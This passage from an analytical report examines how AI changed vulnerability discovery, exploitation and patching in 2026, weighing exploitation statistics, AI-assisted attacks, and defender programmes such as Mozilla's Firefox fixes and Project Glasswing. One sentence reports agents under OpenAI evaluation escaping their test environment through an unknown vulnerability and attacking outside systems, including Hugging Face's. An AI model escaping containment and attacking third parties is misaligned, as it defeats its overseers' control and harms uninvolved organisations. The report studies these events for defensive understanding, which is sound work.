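Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit, but its evidence is much stronger for the writing. The code had long, tutorial-like explanations, a tidy, textbook-like layout and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. But it would look the same if a person had found the flaw by hand and then asked a model to write the code. Google also argues that language models are good at finding this type of error, which makes discovery by AI plausible, but people find such errors too. Google didn't identify the model, but it doesn't believe the criminals used its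 own, Gemini.

Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and a fix is now available. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably also hindered the attack. The case is good evidence that criminals have tried to use AI for an unlisted exploit, but it doesn't show that they can succeed.

The same report describes attackers experimenting with giving a model a library of more than 85,000 real flaws, which a Chinese bug bounty platform had collected between 2010 and 2016, so that it would read new code more like an experienced researcher. Defenders do something similar when they look for variants of known flaws. Wu and colleagues' kernel test suggests that this could work, because one relevant fix or rule raised every model's score. But a library of 85,000 cases is much less focused than a single rule, and Google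 didn't attribute any particular discovery to it.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and then attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Lbath and colleagues count this incident among the independently confirmed cases.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in early September, Google had still not seen attackers automate an attack from start to finish. By mid-November it had, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, which describes a system that Google discovered on a server its operator had left open to the internet. The system ran around the clock, and no person approved the individual attacks. It compared popular website software before and after security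 fixes, worked out what each fix had repaired, wrote an exploit and used it on sites that still had the old version.

The attacker did the same kind of patch diffing as Anthropic's June study, but probably on much easier targets than a browser engine or the Windows kernel. The server also held data stolen from victims, many of them apparently French media and education sites. The stolen data doesn't prove that the automatic exploits worked, because the operator also had tools for guessing passwords.

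IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that such systems still generate conspicuous traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. Many AI-written proofs of concept that don't work are also circulating, including some for two PHP flaws, and defenders have to spend time checking them.

Both of Google's cases came to light partly because the attackers were careless. The criminals in May left a model's explanations in their code, and the operator in November left a server open. Attackers who avoided these mistakes would be much harder to identify as AI users, so case reports probably overrepresent careless attackers.

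### How many flaws attackers exploited

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. If attackers exploited a constant share of disclosed flaws, attacks would also have more than doubled. The share of records rated critical or high rose too, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The rise remains when they compare only records from the same issuers, or only flaws of the same type.

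Attacks grew much more slowly than this in the broadest count. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of exploited flaws, reports in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that 495 flaws showed their first sign of attack in the first half of the year. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVE entries rose by 45%. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE entries fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

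Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 10.5 to 18. The number exploited rose more sharply among flaws that Google rates as high risk, from 28 in 2025 to 75.

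The two totals differ partly because Google counts only flaws that became public and came under attack in the same period, while VulnCheck counts newly attacked flaws of any age. Flaws in website software also made up a third of VulnCheck's list. Some of the list's growth since 2024 reflects better record-keeping, because security firms began assigning CVE numbers to far more flaws in WordPress plugins.

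Most of the increase Google found came from N-days, whose exploitation rose from roughly 2.5 a month in 2025 to 7 a month in 2026. Zero-day attacks rose from 8 a month to 11, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that 22 of the 2026 attacks happened in August. Without August, the 2026 average would be about 9.

Greig's *Google* (2026) quotes the company's suggestion that attackers may find it easier to use AI on fixes and announcements than to look for new zero-days. That fits the laboratory results, in which a published fix made the task much easier. But Google calls this only a possibility. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) also points out that Google's monthly numbers are so small that one attacker's campaign or one large software release can change them noticeably.

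Software makers have fixed reported flaws at about the same pace as before. The most recent quarter in Zero Day Initiative's records had the longest median fix time so far, 148 days, but it includes only 28 fixed cases. Chrome's developers became slightly faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders, taking a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. These figures cover only fixed flaws, so they leave out the growing backlog of reports to volunteer maintainers.

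### Whether attackers prefer flaws that AI found

VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited AI with discovering. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for flaws in general. VulnCheck concludes that flaws found by AI are no more likely to be exploited than others.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The general figure divides newly attacked flaws of any age by the number of new CVE entries, so it includes a flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2026. Flaws credited to AI are nearly all recent, so attackers have had little time to use them. VulnCheck's ratio implies about 35,000 new CVE entries in the half-year. The general rate drops to about 1% if we count only flaws attacked within a year of publication, and to about 0.5% if we count only those attacked within a month.

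Flaws found by AI may therefore attract somewhat more attacks than other flaws of the same age, but 14 cases are too few to establish this because the 95% confidence interval for the 1.3% figure runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

Google found that half of the flaws it classed as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. It rated 58% of the AI group as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the rest. That leaves only about 3% of each group for the two highest ratings, so the difference is less alarming than it sounds.

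Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers point their agents at important infrastructure, where an average flaw does more damage. The public records support this explanation. Lbath and colleagues found that, among CVE records from the same issuers, about the same share were rated critical or high whether or not they credited an AI system.

These figures classify flaws by who found them first, and nearly all the finders in these records are researchers who wanted the flaw fixed. The figures therefore don't measure how often attackers use AI. A person could exploit one of the 14 flaws without any AI, and an attacker who uses a model to find a new flaw doesn't seek credit in a CVE entry.

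A flaw found for defensive purposes can help attackers once it is public. A research agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software from BeyondTrust, a security company. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week. Google calls attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

### Two answers about the speed of attacks

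VulnCheck reports that the median time from a flaw's CVE publication to the first sign of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change, with a median of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. These medians are too far apart to come from the same set of flaws.

| | VulnCheck | Lbath and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of attacked flaws | Its own list, with reports from many organisations | CISA's catalogue |
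| Start of the interval | CVE publication | CVE publication |
| End of the interval | Earliest evidence of an attack | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue |
| Flaws included | All newly attacked flaws, however old | Only those listed within 90 days of the CVE record |
| Latest flaws covered | June 2026 | Mid-July 2026 |
| Median | 120 days, then 80 | 2 to 5 days every year |

The rule about which flaws to include explains most of the disagreement. VulnCheck's medians are long because many of its flaws were already old when attackers first used them. Its data for the two periods look like this:

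| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share of flaws attacked within the first month hardly changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in the first half of 2026. Among the older age groups, the share of flaws more than a year old changed most, falling from 36% to 30%.

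A median can drop for this reason even if attackers haven't become faster. Suppose attackers first use seven flaws after 0, 5, 80, 120, 300, 900 and 1,600 days, which gives a median of 120 days. If they lose interest in the flaws that took 900 and 1,600 days, the median of the other five is 80 days, although attackers didn't use any of those five sooner.

A surge in disclosures has a similar effect, because when far more new flaws are available, a larger share of the flaws attackers start exploiting will be new.

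Lbath and colleagues' 90-day limit excludes old flaws, and applying it to VulnCheck's data nearly removes the disagreement. The median in VulnCheck's 2025 data was 120 days, so at most half of the flaws, or 442, came under attack within 90 days. Attackers had used 256 of them by the day of publication. That is more than half of 442, so the median for this group is the day of publication or earlier. For the first half of 2026, the same calculation puts the median within the first month after publication. With the limit applied, both datasets have a short median, and neither shows attacks speeding up.

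The 90-day limit also deals with censoring, the problem that recent flaws have had less time to come under attack. Suppose attackers always reach half of the flaws they target after 10 days and the other half after 200. A count made in July would include only the fast half of the flaws published in May, so attacks would seem to have accelerated. Lbath and colleagues avoid this by applying the same limit to every year and leaving out any flaw with less than 104 days of follow-up. As a result, they can't tell whether attackers now reach older flaws sooner, and they have no data on flaws published after mid-July 2026.

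Relying on CISA's catalogue also has drawbacks, because CISA may list a flaw only after the first attack and lists only some of the flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had catalogued only 12 of those 61.

VulnCheck's table contains one sign of faster exploitation that neither headline mentions. In half a year, attackers used 75 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in all of 2025, so the rate nearly doubled. The change is too large to be chance, and it agrees with Google's finding that N-days account for most of the growth. The simplest explanation is that attackers had more new flaws to choose from. Earlier publication of CVE entries could also have contributed, by moving some attacks from the first row of the table to the second.

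Other measures of speed are no more conclusive. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, measures the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that the first observed attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Most of this fall happened before language models were finding flaws in real software. A few zero-days that attackers used for months before a patch could also push the average below zero.

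The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time to a CISA listing fell in 2025, while the number of newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 to 146. A small fall would be consistent with Lbath and colleagues' range of 2 to 5 days. Public exploit code, however, now appears slightly later, with a median delay of 5 days in 2026 compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

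Up to the middle of 2026, attackers were exploiting more new flaws, but there is little evidence that they were exploiting each one sooner. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have handled the extra findings without slowing down, or that attackers may not yet have been using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues would capture.

### Attacks that no count includes

An attack on an unlisted vulnerability enters the records only if somebody notices the intrusion, works out which flaw the attacker used and tells the software's maker or the public. The flaw also needs a CVE number to enter CISA's catalogue. If any of these steps fails, the attack is missing from every count in this section.

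In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group says that its figures may not reflect all zero-day exploitation and that every zero-day in the data already has a patch. Flaws that attackers are still using in secret have no patch, so the data excludes them.

The number of detected zero-days could therefore stay almost flat while the real number rises sharply. Suppose attackers used 80 zero-days a month in 2025 and investigators noticed one in ten, for a count of 8. If attackers then used 220 a month but hid them better, so that investigators noticed only one in twenty, the count would be 11. Google reported these same monthly counts for 2025 and 2026, but in this example real use nearly tripled.

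Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam writes in ITPro that models may not yet be good enough to find many important zero-days, or that governments and exploit sellers may be finding large numbers of them and not disclosing them. He thinks the second possibility is less likely because so many researchers are looking for zero-days with AI.

The first explanation is now hard to accept as stated, since models have found thousands of serious flaws for defenders. A better version is that attackers rarely need zero-days. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, so attackers have plenty of known flaws that are easier to use.

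Povolny's argument about the number of researchers has some merit. Because similar models tend to find the same flaws, defenders will often discover one that an attacker is keeping secret. They can then search old records for signs that it was used. This check works less well for flaws in private code, and it may come late. If zero-day attacks still last 312 days on average before disclosure, as they did in Bilge and Dumitraş's 2012 study, many of those that began in summer 2026 won't appear in the records until 2027.

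Counts of exploited flaws also miss attacks in which AI helped in other ways. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant investigated an attack in spring 2026 in which the attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed their own technical problems. A campaign like this doesn't raise the count of newly exploited flaws if it uses only flaws already on the lists, however many victims it has.

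Attack counts that rely on CVE entries can also miss attacks on online services. Large cloud providers often don't request a CVE number when they repair flaws that AI has found in their own systems, so an attack on one of these flaws before the repair would not be counted.

### Warnings from autumn 2026

Warnings became more urgent after the period most of these counts cover. In March 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about a free AI hacking kit that attackers had used against organisations around the world, including banks and government departments.

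Google's threat report followed four days later. According to IT-Administrator, Google found that the speed of the attacks had changed more than the methods, and that attackers still usually got in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Attackers could also buy access to AI models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens from underground shops that relied on stolen accounts.

In November, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, similarly said that attackers were mostly still targeting known, unfixed flaws, but at much greater speed and scale (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Hindustan Times). For example, IT-Administrator reported that a campaign against hundreds of organisations, probably using language models, was under way four days after two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, became public.

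These accounts suggest that, for most organisations, unpatched known flaws were a bigger problem in autumn 2026 than exploits nobody had listed. But Google and the FBI, like the catalogues, can cover only what somebody has detected, and a noisy campaign against hundreds of targets is much easier to detect than a zero-day used against one.

The warnings don't contradict Lbath and colleagues' finding that attacks had not sped up, because that finding covers only flaws published up to mid-July. A study with the same 104 days of follow-up could not include every flaw published by the end of November until mid-March 2027.

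## What happened when defenders searched and repaired first

Attackers can exploit a flaw only while it is still in the software people run. Since February 2026, Mozilla, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have used AI to find and repair flaws before attackers can infer them. They have found flaws much faster than most projects can fix them.

### From a finding to an installed fix

If a company's agent finds the missing length check in Quillpost, people still have to confirm and report the flaw, then write, review, release and install a fix. The company can search faster by running more copies of its agent, but every report about Quillpost goes to the same maintainer.

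*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly unchecked findings can accumulate. Opus 4.6 reported its first Firefox flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers checked it, and the team sent it to Mozilla with a proposed fix. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each report first, which shifted the backlog of checking to Mozilla.

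### Mozilla's experience with Firefox

Only 22 of the 112 real bugs that Anthropic reported in that first round were vulnerabilities. Mozilla still had to sort through them all, pulling in several engineering teams and treating the work like an emergency, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

Mozilla then built its own system, which also removes duplicates, tracks each bug and helps get the fix into a release. Techzine reports that a second language model filters the findings before Mozilla's researchers see them. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. The newer agents could test their guesses by running the browser.

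In 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Mythos Preview had found 271 of these, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about two thirds of them with Mythos Preview or other models. Mozilla's AI searches therefore found roughly 345 of the 423, or about four fifths.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives a high rating to any memory error of a dangerous type that an ordinary action, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. It generally doesn't try to write an exploit, so a high rating doesn't show that a working attack was possible. This saves time for repairs, but nobody knows how many usable attacks the fixes prevented.

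More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Few open-source projects could find that many.

Mozilla argues that making flaws easier to find will favour defenders. Until now, an attacker could spend months looking for one flaw, while the defender had to find all of them. If a model can find every flaw that an expert can, the defender can easily find the same flaws and fix them, so months of searching no longer give the attacker much advantage. Mozilla also says that it doesn't expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of flaw, because people designed Firefox to be understandable. It concludes that the flaws are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all.

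One model's completed search is a poor guide to what the next model will find. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox early in 2026, and about two months later Mythos Preview found 271, though some of the increase came from Mozilla's better tools and a broader search. Mozilla acknowledges that it hasn't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. It also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs might then become harder to find as fast as models get better at finding them.

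Making flaws easier to find also helps attackers, so defenders gain only if they finish the repair first. Even then, attackers can study the fix. In an October 2026 experiment that Lbath and colleagues cite, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only what was public at the time of each release. The Firefox repairs are good evidence that a well-staffed developer can fix hundreds of flaws in a few weeks, but they don't show that attackers will run out of flaws to use.

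### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Within about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May. The report does not give the total number the partners had fixed.

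More is known about the open-source projects that Anthropic itself scans, because it publishes running totals of reports and patches. A mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026) gives the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
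| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Findings pile up at three stages: review, reporting and patching. About 28,000 of the November candidates had neither been reviewed by an outside security firm nor sent directly to a maintainer. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that the maintainer was unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many real ones were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. The number of reports without a known patch tripled between May and November.

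Anthropic counted 421 fixes by about the end of August, and maintainers fixed roughly three flaws a day both before and after that date. At this pace, the 4,458 outstanding reports would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. Anthropic sent most of the reports without outside review, so some will be mistaken or describe harmless bugs, and the backlog of real vulnerabilities is smaller than the number of reports.

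### Why 23,019 findings produced 126 CVEs

In July, The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) compared Anthropic's 23,019 findings with 126 published CVEs. Findings are counted at the start of the process and published CVEs at the end, so the ratio of about 0.5% is not a success rate.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the larger number includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw, counted before anyone had checked it. A CVE is normally published only at the end of coordinated disclosure, and maintainers can instead publish a GitHub advisory or nothing at all. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories, and some findings had received both.

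One CVE can also cover many flaws. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271 from Mythos Preview, under three CVE numbers. Counting only CVEs would miss almost all of this work, so the number of patches is a better measure of progress.

### Explanations for the low number of patches

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the findings and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. In its May report, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day deadline, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded.

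The first reason was much weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, more than 900 of those reports would have had no known patch after five months. Anthropic has since withdrawn some findings as duplicates, but probably too few to change this conclusion. At the assumed rediscovery rate of 50% a year, somebody else would have found about a quarter of the unpatched flaws in those five months.

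Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity bug. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 bugs of that severity they had received, so the average is too optimistic as a forecast because it leaves out the bugs that were still unpatched.

Garrity (2026) independently checked Anthropic's data in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and found 202 fixed flaws in the detailed list, although Anthropic had claimed 421 in its summary. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The security professionals Anthropic hired had agreed with Claude much more often than maintainers did, so maintainers, who know how people use their software, may be applying a stricter standard.

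Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of these may be cases of rediscovery.

### How reports reach the people who can fix them

Other programmes differ greatly in the share of their reports that lead to a fix. Lbath and colleagues compared several, including some that predate AI searches.

| Programme | How developers get the reports | Share fixed |
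| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Sleep | Selected and checked by Google | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected and checked by Google | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through a service built into their normal work | 71% |
| syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | In bulk | 26% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | In bulk | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits | In bulk | 24% |
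| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 5% |

The syzbot result shows that large numbers of automated reports overwhelmed maintainers well before language models could find flaws. But the table doesn't prove that sending fewer, better reports would raise the share fixed to 90%. The programmes look for different kinds of flaws in different software, and the newer programmes include reports that maintainers had only just received.

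Companies that search their own code avoid much of the problem because the people who receive the findings can also change the program. Anthropic says customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of it launching its scanning product. The number of CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while the number from third parties rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI searches so far.

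Receiving many AI findings doesn't necessarily slow each repair. In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed flaws from outside reports that credited an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports overall. Perhaps the AI reports were clearer, or the flaws were easier to fix.

### Repairs written by AI

If repairs slow defenders down, an obvious response is to have models write them. In 2025, the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested systems that found and patched flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source projects. The organisers could score the repairs because they knew where the flaws were, but the results are weaker evidence of how often maintainers would accept such patches in ordinary work.

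By October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from Google's CodeMender agent. The agent tests whether each patch removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and forwards only those that do. The total doesn't show how many patches maintainers rejected.

Patch the Planet gives a more complete count. Trail of Bits lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Its engineers, working with OpenAI's models, had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had merged 472 of those patches, or about 70%. The other 207 were still open, so the final share could be higher. The overall share of fixed reports is low mainly because nobody had yet written patches for the remaining 1,376 issues. This suggests that sending a patch with the report makes a fix much more likely, although the engineers may have started with the clearest and easiest cases.

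Security engineers also worked on these repairs alongside the AI. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that they review the findings before maintainers see them and develop the patches with the projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) adds that the merged changes include new tests and features that maintainers had been meaning to add. A count of merged changes can therefore overstate the number of flaws repaired.

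Maintainers merged every patch that one research agent submitted for an easier task, adapting existing Linux fixes to older versions of the kernel. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes Defense Factory, which goes further by having agents investigate findings and prepare tested fixes for human review. Lbath and colleagues report that developers later had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes, or about one in 190. That is encouraging, but people usually undo a change because it broke something they noticed, and a fix that leaves part of the flaw in place can go unnoticed for years.

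### When a patch passes its tests but is wrong

Checking that an AI-written patch stops the original proof of concept is a weak test, so Anthropic's researchers recommend also running the program's existing tests, though a bad patch can pass both.

Suppose a model repairs Quillpost by cutting every document name to 64 characters. Ana's very long name no longer crashes the program, and ordinary names still print. But Quillpost, like many programs written in C, adds an invisible character to mark the end of each name. A name of exactly 64 characters needs 65 spaces, so the program still writes one character too far. Neither check would catch the mistake unless someone tested a name of that length.

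Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They call a patch that passes the checks only plausible, and advise maintainers to review it as carefully as any other outside contribution. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while repairing old ones. Human fixes can fail too, and Li and Paxson found that 7% of those they studied did not completely remove the flaw. Nobody seems to have measured a comparable rate for AI patches that maintainers have merged.

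curl's maintainers received a suggested repair in November 2026 that was wrong in a more basic way. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says that a report from Anthropic's scanning service had the issue backwards. curl was already doing the safe thing, and the suggested change would have created the very vulnerability that the report warned about.

A second model can catch some of these mistakes. On one benchmark, an AI judge agreed with careful human readings of patches 85% of the time. Suppose 80 of 100 patches are correct and the judge is 85% accurate on both good and bad ones. It would accept 68 good patches and 3 bad ones, cutting the share of bad patches from 20% to about 4%, but it would also reject 12 good ones. The gain would be smaller if the judge tended to misunderstand the same flaws as the model that wrote the patch.

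### The work that reaches maintainers

Six unpaid volunteers assess curl's security reports, Stenberg explains in *The 2026 curl team*. In his weekly email of 19 September 2025, he wrote that they had received two reports that week whose demonstration code didn't use curl at all, and several that were accurate and detailed. Both kinds take time, because a maintainer has to read a report to tell which kind it is.

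curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reports from the bug bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake and reversed it from 1 March. The payments did not return. By mid-March, no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 13 March 2026. The quality of reports improved greatly during the year, but models also improved, so it is hard to say how much ending the payments contributed.

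Mozilla kept its bounty but now requires a simple test case that reproduces the problem. It also now gives its own automatic tools seven days to find a new flaw first, because outsiders had been racing them to claim rewards. Requiring proof seems sensible, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of its effect.

Good reports can still create a lot of work. In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's service in a single email. The maintainers judged 41 to be real problems, but only five of those to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The other 36 were ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four reports, three didn't describe bugs and one had the issue backwards. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few qualified.

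The curl case also shows that a high accuracy rate can be a poor measure of a report's usefulness. About 91% of the reports identified something wrong, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards. Anthropic's overall 94% confirmation rate similarly includes bugs that the maintainer may consider outside the program's security rules.

Several of the curl reports came with patches. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting when Stenberg described the episode. He had spread the reports over several days to avoid overwhelming the team, and said curl might leave the service if the findings remained this minor.

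Maintainers who are happier with AI reports mostly praise the evidence and patches that come with them. Mozilla valued small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and proposed patches. Maintainers quoted by Trail of Bits praised accurate severity ratings and patches that "only needed minor tweaks", though the firm presumably chose favourable comments. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

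curl has tried another way to share the work. It now handles reports of minor vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess them or propose a fix. This gives up secrecy, but for a flaw that many people's models can find and that would do little harm, a short period of secrecy may not be worth much.

### Software that gets little help

The large programmes concentrate on important software, which makes sense when reviewers are scarce. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects, and Patch the Planet was working on 72 codebases. Quillpost would probably be in neither group. Someone could still use an open-weight model to attack its users without the maintainer's involvement.

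Abandoned projects are harder to help because they have no maintainer to ask for help or release a patch. Patch the Planet asks maintainers to apply, and curl joined Anthropic's scanning service at a maintainer's request. A company that distributes an abandoned program could repair its own copy, but users who got the program elsewhere would remain exposed. Publishing the flaw at the deadline would mainly help attackers find it.

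Outsiders can't scan the source code of small companies' private software for free, and these companies may lack both access to the best models and enough staff to deal with the findings. The same applies to programs an organisation has written for its own use. There is no public count of the flaws defenders have found or fixed in such software.

Money is easier to find for searching than for repairs. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Partners can use the credits for repairs too, but credits don't pay a volunteer to review a patch. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders now spend more on reviewing reports, writing patches and adapting them to older versions than on finding more flaws. They infer this from the backlog, since nobody has tested how many more fixes such funding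 would produce.

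## Evidence for defences that do not depend on knowing the exploit

A flaw in an abandoned program may go unfixed for years after somebody finds it, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that only an attacker knows about. In both cases, users need defences that work without a patch. Many security products don't meet this need because they recognise attacks by comparing them with known ones.

Suppose Ana's crashing document becomes public and a security company writes a signature for it, a rule that blocks any document with the same name. A document with a different long name would get past the rule. A better signature would block every name longer than 64 characters, but nobody can write it before learning about the missing length check. The company can't write any signature for a flaw known only to an attacker.

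Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) report in *Zero Day Attacks* that Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component, had existed for more than eight years when it became public in 2021, and that several vendors could detect variations of the attack immediately afterwards. They found no report of a machine-learning detector detecting it earlier. This does not necessarily show that the detectors failed, because they watch for attacks and there may have been none to detect.

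### Memory-safe languages

Quillpost's missing length check is dangerous because C, the language its author used, lets a program write past the end of the space reserved for a name. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java normally check for this automatically. In Rust, Ana's long name might still stop the program, but it wouldn't overwrite other data, so nobody could use the crash to take control of the print server.

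The best evidence comes from Android. Memory errors made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, to a projected 36 for 2024, so the smaller share is not only due to an increase in other kinds of flaw.

Android's developers achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, not by rewriting the old code. Google explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that their number falls as the code ages. In the earlier example, a project that added 100 flaws and fixed a quarter of the existing ones each year settled at about 400. If a safer language cuts the new flaws to 20 a year and nobody rewrites the old code, the total still falls to about 156 after five years and eventually settles at 80.

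The decay describes flaws that people found and reported. AI agents have since found serious flaws in code that is decades old, so old code probably contains more of them than the decay suggests. Lbath and colleagues list removing whole classes of flaws from existing code as an open problem. The translations from C to safe Rust that they cite cover at most a few thousand lines, but the studies are from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well be able to translate more.

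Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Its roughly 5 million lines of Rust had produced one, or 0.2 per million. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if they had missed 99 of every 100 flaws, the density would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++. Using Rust doesn't seem to have slowed developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers undid medium and large ones only about a quarter as often.

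The rate isn't zero because Rust programmers can still handle memory directly in blocks of code marked "unsafe", for example to control hardware. These blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. The one Rust flaw was a mistake in unsafe code that let an image library write past the end of its memory. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's default memory manager would have prevented an exploit anyway, because it surrounds some areas of memory with forbidden zones, and a program that writes there crashes.

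Carlini and colleagues describe a similar mistake in a memory-safe program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. Mythos Preview found that the mistake let a malicious customer write into the host computer's memory, but couldn't produce a working exploit.

Memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as the Quillpost flaw that lets one employee print another's documents. Jibunoh and colleagues found memory errors behind about 71% of the zero-days in their records and logic or design errors behind 19%. If software makers eliminated memory errors, attackers would lose their most common way in, but they would presumably look harder for logic errors. Logic errors already make up most of the flaws that Palo Alto Networks' AI search found.

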